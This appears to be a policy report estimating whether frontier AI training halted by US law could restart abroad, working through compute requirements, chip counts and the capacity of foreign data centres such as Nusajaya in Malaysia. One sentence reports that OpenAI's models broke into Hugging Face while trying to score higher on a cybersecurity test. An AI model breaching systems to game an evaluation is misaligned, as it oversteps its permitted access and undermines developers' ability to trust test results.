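# Whether halted frontier AI work could find the computing power to restart abroad

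## What would have to move for halted AI work to restart abroad

Frontier AI work is the research, experiments and training runs that produce the most capable AI models of the time. Most of the computing power it uses is in the United States, so a US decision to halt or slow the work would affect much of it. Researchers, companies and investors who wanted to continue could try to do so in another country. Their success would depend on what they could take with them and what they could find there.

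Suppose Congress forbids anyone on US soil to train an AI model with more than a fixed amount of computation. Companies may keep selling their existing models, and small experiments stay legal. Two hundred researchers at a leading laboratory think the law is a mistake, so they resign, find backers and look for a country where they can train the model they had been planning. The United States is the slowing country, and the country that takes them in is the host country.

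Leakage is the share of the halted work that continues in host countries, undoing part of the slowdown. Climate policy has the same problem, also called leakage. When one country taxes carbon emissions, some of its steelmaking may move to a country without the tax, and the emissions resume there. Compute, the computing power used to develop and run AI models, gives a rough measure of leakage. If the halted projects used 100 units of compute a month and their successors abroad use 15, leakage is 15 percent.

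Leakage is the extra work that appears abroad because the slowing country stopped it at home. A common objection to any slowdown is about something slightly different, which is that foreign competitors would keep going. Justin Boitano of the chip designer Nvidia told Politico that if the United States slowed, "the rest of the world isn't going to slow down", a remark that Captain Compliance's *AI Labs Want to Slow Risky Model Testing* repeats. Boitano may well be right, and that may be reason enough to oppose a slowdown, but a Chinese laboratory that trains the model it was going to train anyway has taken over none of the halted American work.

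### Chips, clusters and training runs

An AI chip is a high-end data-centre processor that does a very large number of simple calculations at once. AI chips developed from graphics processors, which researchers began using to train AI systems around 2010 to 2012, according to *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024).

A current AI model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, which are set during training. Chips run a batch of data through the model, measure how far its output is from the right answer, work out how to change each weight to shrink the error, and make the change. They repeat this for many batches. The whole process is called a training run, and its size is the total number of arithmetic operations it uses, counted in FLOP. A single chip would take far too long, so thousands share the job, and they need very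 fast connections to exchange their weight changes constantly. A set of AI chips with fast enough connections to work on one training run is called a cluster.

Serving users differs from training because the work can be split among many small groups of chips. Each group runs its own copy of the finished model and answers requests without help from the others. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) discusses a safeguard that depends on this difference. If 128 chips have fast links to one another and a very slow link to the outside, they can still send text to users but cannot pass on the corrections that a bigger training run needs.

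Because training a model and serving it to users are different jobs, the slowing country can ban large training runs and still keep its chatbots and other existing products running. The difference also means that a foreign data centre full of AI chips may be a poor place for the two hundred researchers to train a model, if its owner built it for serving and the links between its chips are slow. Training and serving are less distinct than they used to be, because part of modern training consists of letting a model attempt tasks and rewarding the good attempts, and producing those attempts is much the same job as serving.

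### How easily each input crosses a border

Weights, code and data are the easiest things to move. Sastry and colleagues class data, algorithms and trained models as goods that are easy to share and that one person can use without leaving less for others. The weights of a trillion-parameter model, at two bytes per parameter, take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive. Training code is much smaller. Training data is bulkier, but a lot of it comes from the public internet, and companies already send much of their data labelling to lower-wage countries.

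The laboratory owns the weights and the code, so researchers who took them abroad would be stealing them. If the whole company moved, it could bring its own weights, subject to any export law that applied. Researchers who left with nothing could start from a model that anyone can download, such as Kimi K3 from the Chinese company Moonshot. However, Captain Compliance cites a joint US-British evaluation that found Kimi K3 behind the leading Western systems in important respects.

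People can move abroad, and democratic governments seldom forbid their citizens to leave. But families, mortgages and shares in their employers may keep them at home, and they would need work permits, so it is hard to guess how many would go. Those who did would take a good deal of knowledge with them. Sastry and colleagues point out that the inventors of the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, had roughly the same data and compute as earlier researchers but added a new idea.

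Money is easy to move abroad by bank transfer, but raising enough of it would be hard. Few investors or governments can pay for a frontier project, and the country slowing AI work could forbid its own investors to fund one elsewhere.

The researchers would have to find a willing host country. Its government would be helping to undo another country's safety policy, and might depend on that country for trade, defence or AI chips.

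A large data centre's power supply is very hard to move. Neighbouring countries trade electricity, but the data centre needs a high-capacity grid connection at its own site, and new power stations and grid connections usually take years to build. The researchers would have to go where enough power is already available, or wait for new supply.

Chips are as easy to transport as other goods, but they are still likely to be the hardest item on the list to get. They can't be copied like files, and the researchers need thousands of them with fast links between them. A government can also require an export licence, which is official permission to send a controlled item to a given country or buyer, for each shipment. The researchers can avoid importing or owning chips through remote access, which means using chips in another country over a network.

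### Why compute is easier to govern than knowledge

Sastry and colleagues largely shaped the current idea of governing AI through its hardware, which they base on four properties of compute.

- Detectability: large-scale training often takes thousands of specialised chips in a big data centre that draws a lot of power, and such a place is hard to hide.
- Excludability: whoever holds the chips can keep other people off them. It is much more difficult to restrict access to an algorithm or a trained model.
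- Quantifiability: officials can measure computing power, report it and check the reports.
- Supply chain concentration: a handful of companies dominate the design of AI chips, their fabrication, and the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

These properties are not equally important when work moves abroad openly. Detection matters most against secret projects, and researchers with a host government's approval have no reason to hide. Against such researchers, the slowing country needs the power to withhold chips, which comes from excludability and the narrow supply chain. Once a chip has been sold and shipped, much of that power passes to the new owner, who may be willing to rent the chip out. Counting chips helps mainly in judging the danger beforehand, because an assessor can compare the computing power the work needs with what exists in other countries.

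Sastry and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in compute controls. Better algorithms and hardware let developers do more with fewer chips, and some dangerous models may need little compute. Controls also give people a reason to smuggle, look for loopholes or build their own supply chain. The researchers focus on deep learning, the branch of AI that uses large neural networks, and acknowledge in a footnote that this choice biases their analysis towards finding compute important. This bias matters little for frontier models, which are deep learning systems with very large compute budgets.

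Distributed training, which spreads one run over several data centres, makes leakage harder to assess. Scher and Thiergart expect advances in the technique to let many sites work as one. They give 5,000 chips as an example of a small-to-medium amount of compute that could be combined with others like it to carry out a large run. This is one reason they prefer tracking chips to searching for data centres. A list of the biggest foreign clusters could also understate the computing power available in a host country that has several medium-sized sites with good connections between them.

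Scher and Thiergart describe one situation in which the United States could act alone. If strong export controls on chips and very strong security around model weights preserved the American lead, the federal government could control frontier development through domestic rules without fearing that it would happen elsewhere, at least in the short term. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also pairs slowing down with chip policy. According to *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he answers worries about China partly by pointing to other ways of restraining it, and he backs three bills for that purpose, one of them named Chip Security.

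### Slowdowns in force and proposed in late 2026

No slowdown now in force stops frontier work across the United States. The clearest example is at a single company, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It has delayed pretraining (the first main stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement, reproduced in StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, gives two main purposes, which are better security for the model's weights and better alignment (how reliably the model behaves as its developers intend). Amodei calls six weeks very substantial in a race where US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. If that is right, Scher and Thiergart's go-it-alone case depends on a short lead.

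Anthropic is still selling its current models in the meantime, and is moving more than 100 technical employees from capabilities work to projects that include alignment (Rojas, 2026, *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*). It will also wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on more capable successors (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). OpenAI stopped training earlier in the year after its models broke into the developer platform Hugging Face while trying to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Kahn (2026) reports that the pause lasted two weeks.

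Pauses of this kind give nobody much reason to emigrate. The company keeps its chips and staff, and an impatient researcher can join a rival in the same city. The pressure falls on the company that slows down by itself, the problem described in the headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). People would have a reason to move the work abroad only if the law bound every American company at once.

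Three bills in Congress come closer to that, though none is law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them. All three would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and give the government power to block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards.

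The SAFE AI Act, so far a discussion draft, goes furthest. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that evaluates AI models, make companies set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the inputs to developing them. Compute is the obvious input to limit, so this clause could produce a law much like the one in the example of the two hundred researchers. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, Hashim and colleagues note, though the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency halting orders almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), says the emergency authority is targeted at models that pose a serious and immediate danger.

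What moves abroad would depend on which power a government uses. If it blocks a model's release, the developer can go on training at home and has a reason to look for customers abroad. If it limits capability growth or compute, the developer has a reason to move the research abroad. Other bills would impose neither kind of restriction. *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH FOR AI* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) presents the AI Kill Switch Act, which would make developers of the most powerful systems maintain the technical means to throttle, suspend or shut them down. The Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act would have the government track how far AI systems can carry out AI research by themselves.

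Few people support a complete halt, even among those who want to go slower. Lotz reports that Amodei calls pausing or halting progress "infeasible and undesirable". According to the Office of Rep. Whitesides, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed Pacing the Frontier, a July statement that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. An international effort would reduce the number of countries where halted work could restart, which a purely American law could not do.

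### The questions in order

Estimating leakage from a slowdown requires answering six questions. They are best answered in order, because an early answer can settle the matter. If no foreign cluster is big enough, for example, it does not matter who would be willing to rent one out.

1. How much compute does the halted work need, both in total and within a single cluster?
2. Which clusters outside the slowing country are large enough today, and how soon will others open?
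3. Who controls the chips in them, and what can the slowing country's law do about further exports or about a company that leaves?
4. Would the owners of those chips rent them to the newcomers, in sufficient numbers and for as long as the work takes?
5. Would the work run short of chips first, or of researchers willing to move?
6. Which other governments would slow down too, by treaty or by their own choice, and so drop off the list of hosts?

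## How to work out how much compute the relocated work needs

The two hundred researchers know roughly how large a training run they want, and a host country has a certain number of chips. A short formula connects the two:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak speed per chip × utilisation × seconds

The first term is the number of chips that work on the run at the same time. Clusters abroad hold many kinds of chip, so the simplest unit is the H100-equivalent (H100e). A cluster's size in H100e is the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined peak speed. Peak speed is the number of operations a chip could do each second if nothing slowed it down. For 16-bit arithmetic, the usual kind for training, an H100's peak speed is 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, or about a million billion operations per second.

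Utilisation is the fraction of that speed a run achieves in practice. It falls below 100 percent because chips wait for data from memory or other chips, and because work stops when a part fails. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assumed 15 to 35 percent for pretraining when they estimated costs at two Chinese companies. This range is lower than usual because they assumed the companies used H800 chips, which Nvidia made for the Chinese market. An H800 matches the H100's peak speed but has slower memory and links between chips. If a host country's chips are similarly limited, an H100e count will overstate what they can do.

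The last term is the length of the run. Ninety days is about 7.8 million seconds.

At 35 percent utilisation, one H100 completes 2.7 × 10²¹ FLOP in 90 days (0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds). Dividing the size of the run by that figure gives the number of chips. A run of 10²⁴ FLOP needs about 370 H100e, one of 10²⁶ needs about 37,000, and one of 10²⁷ needs about 370,000.

### Precision, utilisation and time

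Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI computing worldwide, counts H100e by 8-bit speed, according to its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026). Bits are the binary digits a chip uses to store each number, and using fewer makes the arithmetic faster but less exact. An H100 reaches 1.98 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8 bits, twice its 16-bit speed. Multiplying a cluster's H100e by the 8-bit speed therefore gives a total that must be halved for a 16-bit run. The H100e count itself doesn't need halving, since 100,000 H100e still equal about 100,000 H100s. The worked example already uses the 16-bit speed, so its results don't need halving either. The conversion is slightly off for chips whose 16-bit speed is not exactly half their 8-bit speed.

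The number of chips needed varies a lot with the assumptions. The first row below is the worked example, and each later row changes only the assumptions listed in it.

| Assumptions | H100e for 10²⁶ FLOP | H100e for 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 35% utilisation, 90 days, 16-bit | 37,000 | 370,000 |
| 15% utilisation | 87,000 | 870,000 |
| 180 days | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| 270 days | 12,000 | 120,000 |
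| 8-bit arithmetic throughout | 19,000 | 190,000 |
| 180 days and 8-bit arithmetic | 9,300 | 93,000 |

The 8-bit rows are optimistic, because some steps in training need more exact arithmetic and it is harder to keep a chip busy at double the speed. Denain and Wu put the H800's 8-bit speed at only about 1.5 times its 16-bit speed, and just one model in their sample used 8-bit training. The researchers also can't expect much help from utilisation, which Epoch AI found rising by a factor of only about 1.1 a year in a small sample of 22 models.

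Training for longer further reduces the number of chips needed, up to a point. Epoch AI estimates that a run longer than about nine months doesn't make economic sense, because a rival who starts later, with better chips, better methods and a bigger budget, can finish first or finish with a better model.

### The largest runs so far

For some time the largest known training run was that of Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI (now SpaceXAI), which Epoch AI estimates took about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. More recently, Parekh (2026), citing the New York Times, reported in *AI* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took nearly an octillion (10²⁷) calculations. OpenAI's first GPT model, in 2018, took about a fifty-millionth of that.

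Under the worked example's assumptions, a run the size of Grok 4's needs about 190,000 H100e, and one the size of GPT-6 Astra's needs about 370,000. Denain and Wu assume that each chip costs $1.50 to $3 an hour, which would put the larger run's computing cost at $1.2 billion to $2.4 billion.

These estimates are rough. When a developer discloses too little to calculate training compute, Epoch AI sometimes infers it from the model's benchmark scores. If the true compute is double the estimate, the relocated work will need twice as many chips.

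Extrapolating from past growth is also risky. Epoch AI finds that the training compute of frontier language models has grown roughly fivefold a year since 2020, with a likely range of four to six. But GPT-6 Astra's figure is only about twice that of Grok 4, which was released a year earlier. Growth among known training runs has recently been slower than the trend, though companies may have carried out larger, undisclosed runs.

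A bigger run does not guarantee a better model either. *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, an article in the AI news outlet Transformer, notes that Grok 4's developers pretrained it on more data than any other model, but testers did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4. Some people suspect that Grok 4 lacked algorithmic improvements other laboratories had made. If so, researchers who left a leading laboratory knowing its best methods could get by with less compute than the largest runs used.

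### Experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning

The run that produces a released model comes at the end of a long series of trials. Laboratories also need chips to train smaller versions to see which ideas work, to produce synthetic data (text and other material that models generate for training other models), and to train models they never release.

Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024. The final runs of its released models, including GPT-4.5, accounted for only about 10 percent of that. Epoch AI reached the 10 percent figure by estimating the cloud cost of the final run for each model OpenAI released or published between the second quarter of 2024 and the first quarter of 2025, excluding the "derisking runs" that came before.

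Two much smaller Chinese companies spent similar shares of their compute money on final training runs. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their compute spending when they went public in January 2026, and Denain and Wu compared it with the estimated cost of training the companies' models. Final runs took 22.6 percent of MiniMax's $141 million and 12.3 percent of Z.ai's $216 million. The MiniMax figure depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which could have cost between $5 million and $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent.

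These are all shares of spending. The final runs would probably take a larger share of the FLOP, because experiments use chips less efficiently. Jobs fail, researchers stop to fix errors, and chips sit idle between trials. Spending is still the more useful measure for judging leakage, because the relocated laboratory has to obtain a chip whether or not the chip is busy.

To turn the shares into a number of chips, suppose the researchers get a cluster just large enough to complete their final run in 90 days, and keep it for a year. The final run then takes a quarter of the cluster's time. If that run makes up 22.6 percent of their research compute, as at MiniMax, the same cluster can do almost everything else in the other nine months. If it makes up only 10 percent, as at OpenAI, they need about two and a half times as many chips over the year.

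Only the final run needs a very large cluster. The additional chips can be somewhere else, because most experiments are far smaller than the final run and synthetic data generation is easy to split among separate groups of chips.

Reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model's good attempts at tasks, also increases the number of chips needed. Chips spend much of this stage producing attempts, which uses them less efficiently than pretraining does. Denain and Wu assume a utilisation of 5 to 20 percent in their main text and 1 to 10 percent in their appendix, which shows how uncertain the figure is. If a run of 10²⁷ FLOP is split equally between pretraining and reinforcement learning, and utilisation during reinforcement learning is 10 percent, the pretraining half would occupy about 190,000 H100e for 90 days and the other half would occupy about 650,000. Doing both within 90 days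 would take about 840,000 H100e, more than twice the figure in the worked example.

### Three goals and what each would take

How much compute the researchers need depends on their goal. They might want to study algorithms on small models, reproduce a frontier model from 2025, or keep up with the current frontier. The table gives a rough range for each goal.

| Goal | H100e for the largest run | H100e for all research, through the year |
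|---|---|---|
| Algorithm research on small models | up to 370 | several hundred to 16,000 |
| Repeating a 2025 frontier model | 28,000 to 190,000 | 60,000 to 370,000 |
| Keeping pace with the 2026 frontier | 370,000 to 840,000 | 0.7 to 2.6 million |

For algorithm research, 370 H100e are enough for one 90-day run of 10²⁴ FLOP, or ten consecutive nine-day runs of 10²³ FLOP. A serious programme would want to run many experiments at once. The closest evidence on how much compute it would need is the budgets of MiniMax and Z.ai. At $1.50 to $3 per H100-hour, MiniMax's spending would have paid for about 5,400 to 10,700 H100s running all year, and Z.ai's for 8,200 to 16,400. Both companies' spending also covered training full-sized products, so 16,000 H100s is a high estimate for a team that only wants to study algorithms.

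A research method that works on small models can fail on a large one. Sholto Douglas of Anthropic, quoted in Transformer, calls experiments essential before a laboratory commits to a long and costly pretraining run. A team with a few hundred chips could find promising ideas but would have trouble proving that they work on large models. In the example, Congress leaves small experiments legal, so the researchers would need to take them abroad only if a stricter law banned them too.

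Repeating a 2025 frontier model would take between 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for Claude Opus 4, and 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, the figure for Grok 4. That requires 56,000 to 190,000 H100e for 90 days, or as few as 28,000 over 180 days for the smaller training run. The yearly totals in the table assume that final runs take the same share of compute as at the Chinese companies, because those companies were also following a frontier that others had set.

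Denain and Wu expected followers to need fewer experiments. Ideas spread through publications and rumours, and a follower can train on a leading model's output. Anthropic disclosed that MiniMax had extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude. MiniMax's higher share for final runs fits this expectation, but Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to settle the question. Researchers who had worked on the original model would have an advantage over MiniMax and Z.ai because they would remember which experiments failed.

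Keeping pace is much harder. The final run alone would take 370,000 H100e, or 840,000 if half of it were reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.74 million H100e in total at the end of 2025, with a likely range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. The estimate starts from OpenAI's disclosure that it had 1.9 gigawatts of computing. A separate calculation from its cloud spending gave 1.64 million. About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025 went to research and development and the rest to serving users, which implies about 870,000 H100e for research and development.

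Anthropic had about 1.19 million H100e at the same date. Epoch AI reports that it spent $4.1 billion on research compute in 2025 and $2.7 billion on serving users. If its chips were divided in the same proportion, around 720,000 were used for research. This is the low end of the range for keeping pace. The high end allows for growth since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly three times as much as in 2025, and if its research chips also tripled, it would have 2.6 million of them by the end of the year. Running its own products is a separate expense, which a relocated laboratory could avoid at first if its backers did not need the revenue.

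### How the requirement moves

As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute. If better methods cut that amount by two-thirds every year, a model that once needed 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP would need 1.7 × 10²⁶ a year later and about 0.6 × 10²⁶ the year after that. The cluster for a 90-day run would shrink from 190,000 H100e to 62,000 and then to 21,000, which many more countries could provide.

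The two-thirds figure is only an illustration, and some of the best-known evidence of falling costs concerns running models rather than training them. Epoch AI found that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less. It also found that the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the level. A model that is cheap to run may still have been expensive to train, especially if its developers trained it on a larger model's output.

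GPT-5 is better evidence on training. Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's, even though GPT-5 was the later flagship. But Epoch AI thinks the total compute for developing GPT-5, including experiments, was probably higher. OpenAI would then have achieved much of the saving in the final run by using more compute on experiments. A follower who already knows the results gets the saving without having to repeat those experiments.

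Hardware growth has also made it easier to repeat past frontier training runs. OpenAI took 90 to 100 days to train the original GPT-4. By December 2025, Microsoft's Fairwater site in Atlanta could do 23 runs of that size every month, according to *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* (Lee, 2025).

The same growth makes the current frontier harder to match. Epoch AI finds that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which means it grows by a factor of about 3.3 each year. SpaceXAI's Colossus 1 held the record in September 2024 with 100,000 H100e. By March 2026 an Amazon site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Anthropic uses, had reached 690,000. Epoch AI projected that Colossus 2 would reach 1.1 million by July, and in November its *Our latest work* described Colossus 2 as the world's largest AI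 data centre. Epoch AI projects that later sites will reach 2 million in October 2027 and 3.7 million at the start of 2028.

Fairwater Atlanta had the most computing power of any site in October 2025, at 370,000 H100e, but that would have been only a third of Colossus 2's projected capacity nine months later. At that pace, a host country that opened a cluster of record size and then stopped building would, within a year or two, have too little compute to train the largest models.

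The seven-month figure rests on less than two years of records, and growth over a longer period was slower. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) found that the 16-bit performance of leading systems doubled every nine months between 2019 and 2025. About half of that growth came from adding chips and half from using better ones. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* estimates that the computing power of new AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, which is close to the slower rate. Because the record site has been growing faster than chip sales, matching it takes a larger share of the world's chip supply each year.

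All of these trends come from a period when developers were not deliberately slowing down, and a slowdown would change them. If American laboratories stopped enlarging their training runs, a relocated team could match them with 2026 levels of compute, and would have to increase its compute only as fast as the developers who had not stopped, many of them Chinese. It could also train a model for longer, because fewer rivals could overtake it in the meantime. But followers would no longer be able to learn what works from new leading American models. If the slowdown also reduced algorithm research, the compute needed to reach a given capability would fall more slowly.

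### Training across several sites

The figures for the largest run assume that all the chips are in one place, but developers have already trained frontier models across several clusters. Two examples from 2025 are GPT-4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, according to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits*.

The obstacle is the traffic between sites. In the simplest arrangement, each site trains a full copy of the model on its own share of the data. After every batch, it combines its weight changes with those from the other sites so that the copies stay identical. For a trillion-parameter model, each site must send and receive two terabytes per batch. This takes 16 seconds over a link of one terabit per second, or 27 minutes over an ordinary business connection of ten gigabits per second.

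Whether 16 seconds is too long depends on how often the sites must exchange data. If a 90-day run consists of 100,000 batches, one finishes every 78 seconds. A terabit link can keep up, particularly if the chips start on the next batch while the data is still moving, but the ten-gigabit connection is far too slow. The sites can also exchange data less often, each training alone for many batches before they combine their changes. This works over slower links, but their copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and the model may learn less from the same compute.

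Reinforcement learning is easier to divide across sites. A distant site can run its own copy of the model, have it attempt tasks, and send back the attempts and scores, which are mostly text and take up little space. The site needs new weights only from time to time. In the earlier example of a run that is half pretraining and half reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning takes more than three-quarters of the chip time, and much of that work could happen away from the main cluster.

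Four sites of about 93,000 H100e each, joined by fast links, could in principle replace one of 370,000. American companies could do the same at a larger scale. Microsoft and OpenAI both use the Fairwater sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which by Epoch AI's estimates and projections would hold about 740,000 and 450,000 H100e by mid-2026. A single run across the two would have more chips than Colossus 2. Pilz and colleagues expect power shortages to push companies further towards splitting runs across sites, since on past trends the leading system of 2030 would need nine gigawatts, the output of nine nuclear reactors.

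Spreading a run across sites doesn't reduce the total compute it needs, and any time the chips spend waiting for distant sites increases it. Every site must also be available for the same months. OpenAI and Google could each arrange that within one company or with a close partner. The two hundred researchers might have to negotiate with four owners, possibly under four governments, and they would lose a quarter of their chips if one site dropped out partway through.

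## Which large clusters already operate outside the United States

Under the worked example's assumptions, the largest known training run needs about 370,000 H100e for 90 days, either in one cluster or at a few sites connected by very fast links. Customs records and satellite images help show where that much compute exists abroad. The records give a rough total for each country, and the images show how much of it is in one place.

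### National shares

Since 2022, 72 percent of the world's AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. That leaves about 18 percent for all other countries combined.

Epoch AI makes this estimate from customs records and data on domestic production. Customs offices record imports and exports, so AI servers that were imported and never re-exported should still be in the country. Chips that a country makes for itself don't pass through customs, so the estimate needs production data to count them, especially for China.

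Smuggling can distort trade records. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. If so, those chips would still appear to be in Malaysia based on its records alone.

Converting the 18 percent into a number of chips requires a world total. The sites on Epoch AI's list of data centres, which the website Globaia republished in September 2026, added up to 13.9 million H100e at the start of that month. Epoch AI estimated that its list covered about 44 percent of the world's AI compute at the time, which implies roughly 32 million H100e worldwide. A second method gives a similar total. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* put all deliveries up to late 2025 at roughly 15 million H100e, and its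 *AI chips* puts the growth of compute capacity at 2.6 times a year. Ten months of growth at that rate would bring the total to about 33 million.

If the world had 32 million H100 equivalents in September, the United States had about 23 million, China 3.2 million and everyone else 5.8 million. These figures are loose because Epoch AI's latest estimate of its own coverage has a 90 percent range of 30 to 79 percent. With a range that wide, the figure for everyone else could be anywhere from about 3 to 8 million.

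Even 3 million H100e is more than the 2.6 million at the top of the range for keeping pace with the frontier, so there is enough total compute outside the United States and China. But it is spread over many countries and sites, and other people are already using it.

### How to size a data centre from above

Few owners publish how many chips a data centre holds, so Epoch AI estimates the number from the equipment around the building. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists three features that distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse: large cooling units outside or on the roof, rows of backup generators, and an electrical substation. Analysts count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and use that figure to estimate the site's IT power, the electrical capacity available to the computers. They then infer the type of chip from the owner's known purchases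 and the site's opening date.

The cloud company CoreWeave rents a small site at Øvrebø, Norway, with 42 megawatts of power, from which we can estimate its computing capacity. One Nvidia B200 chip, with its share of the servers and other equipment, needs about 2.1 kilowatts, so the site can run about 20,000 of them. Each B200 has about 2.5 times the peak speed of an H100, which makes the site equivalent to about 51,000 H100s.

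Epoch AI finds that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time. Its compute estimates are less certain, because the analysts may also have guessed the wrong chip.

### DayOne Nusajaya

One foreign site appears big enough for a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. The data-centre company DayOne runs it in Johor Bahru, Malaysia, across the strait from Singapore. Epoch AI's *DayOne Nusajaya* puts it at 584,000 H100 equivalents and 473 megawatts of IT power, with a capital cost of $17.9 billion. The chips are probably Nvidia H100s and B300s. Epoch AI has been unable to identify their owner.

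Land clearing began in June 2023. By the end of 2024, two buildings were running, with about 34,000 H100e between them. Four more had opened by January 2026, bringing the site to 282,000 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that the last four reached full capacity at the start of October.

At 35 percent utilisation and 16-bit arithmetic, the whole site could complete the following in 90 days:

584,000 chips × 0.99 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second × 0.35 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 1.6 × 10²⁷ FLOP

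That is about three times the estimate for Grok 4 and 1.6 times the figure for GPT-6 Astra. If half of a 10²⁷ FLOP run were reinforcement learning, Nusajaya would need about 130 days.

The first reason to be careful with this result is that more than half of the compute is in the last four buildings, and nobody has published an image of them in operation. They were still under construction at their edges in spring 2026. Epoch AI allowed three months to finish them and three more to fill them with working chips. If they are late, the site can do about 7.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, and a run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would take about four months.

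DayOne's own figures also look lower than Epoch AI's. DayOne's *OUR MARKETS* lists 478 megawatts of certified capacity across Nusajaya and a second Johor campus, Kempas. Epoch AI attributes nearly that much to Nusajaya alone, without counting three older buildings there. DayOne's page may be old, or some buildings may lack the certificate. In January, DayOne had 390 megawatts in service in Johor. Epoch AI assigned 240 of those to the newer Nusajaya buildings, so about 150 were elsewhere. If 478 megawatts is the total, subtracting those 150 leaves the newer buildings with roughly 330 megawatts, or about 400,000 H100e. That would still be just enough for GPT-6 Astra's run in 90 days.

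How the campus's buildings are networked is a bigger unknown. Epoch AI treats buildings as one data centre if they are near each other and share an operator or hardware owner, whether or not fast links connect them. The eight newer buildings at Nusajaya hold roughly 60,000 to 75,000 H100e each. If each building serves a different customer, or if the owner intended the chips for answering users' requests, the largest cluster on the campus may be a single building. One building could repeat the training of a smaller 2025 model in 90 days but would need more than a year to match GPT-6 Astra.

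Nusajaya has more compute than the world's largest site had in October 2025, but five American sites are now bigger. The smallest of the five, Microsoft's Fairwater Atlanta, has 769,000 H100e. Colossus 2 in Tennessee has 1,475,000, about two and a half times as many as Nusajaya. A laboratory that rented every chip at Nusajaya would have enough for one very large run, but less than the 700,000 H100e at the low end of the range for a full year of frontier research.

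### Smaller sites and the Chinese ones

Most of the other foreign sites with published estimates are far smaller. The table lists seven of them, with Nusajaya and Colossus 2 for comparison. The last column uses the same assumptions as the calculation above and also assumes that all the chips at a site can work together.

| Site | Chip owner | H100e | IT power (MW) | Largest 90-day run (10²⁶ FLOP) |
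|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, United States | SpaceXAI | 1,475,000 | 1,246 | 40 |
| Nusajaya, Malaysia | unknown | 584,000 | 473 | 16 |
| Waltham Cross, United Kingdom | Google | 124,000 | 88 | 3.3 |
| Bayin Ulanqab, China | possibly ByteDance | 123,000 | 221 | 3.3 |
| Batam, Indonesia | probably Oracle | 84,000 | 72 | 2.3 |
| Horinger, China | Huawei | 81,000 | 170 | 2.2 |
| Øvrebø, Norway | CoreWeave | 51,000 | 42 | 1.4 |
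| Southgate, Melbourne, Australia | Firmus | 46,000 | 41 | 1.3 |
| Zhangbei, China | Alibaba | 32,000 | 169 | 0.9 |

None of the seven smaller sites could complete a training run of Grok 4's size in 90 days. Waltham Cross and Bayin Ulanqab could do it in about four and a half months. The Norwegian and Australian sites could complete a run of Claude Opus 4's estimated size in 100 to 110 days. Every site in the table has more chips than algorithm research on small models needs.

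Batam and Nusajaya lie on opposite sides of Singapore, close enough for fast links to be practical. Together they would have 668,000 H100e, but the researchers would need agreements with at least two chip owners in two countries.

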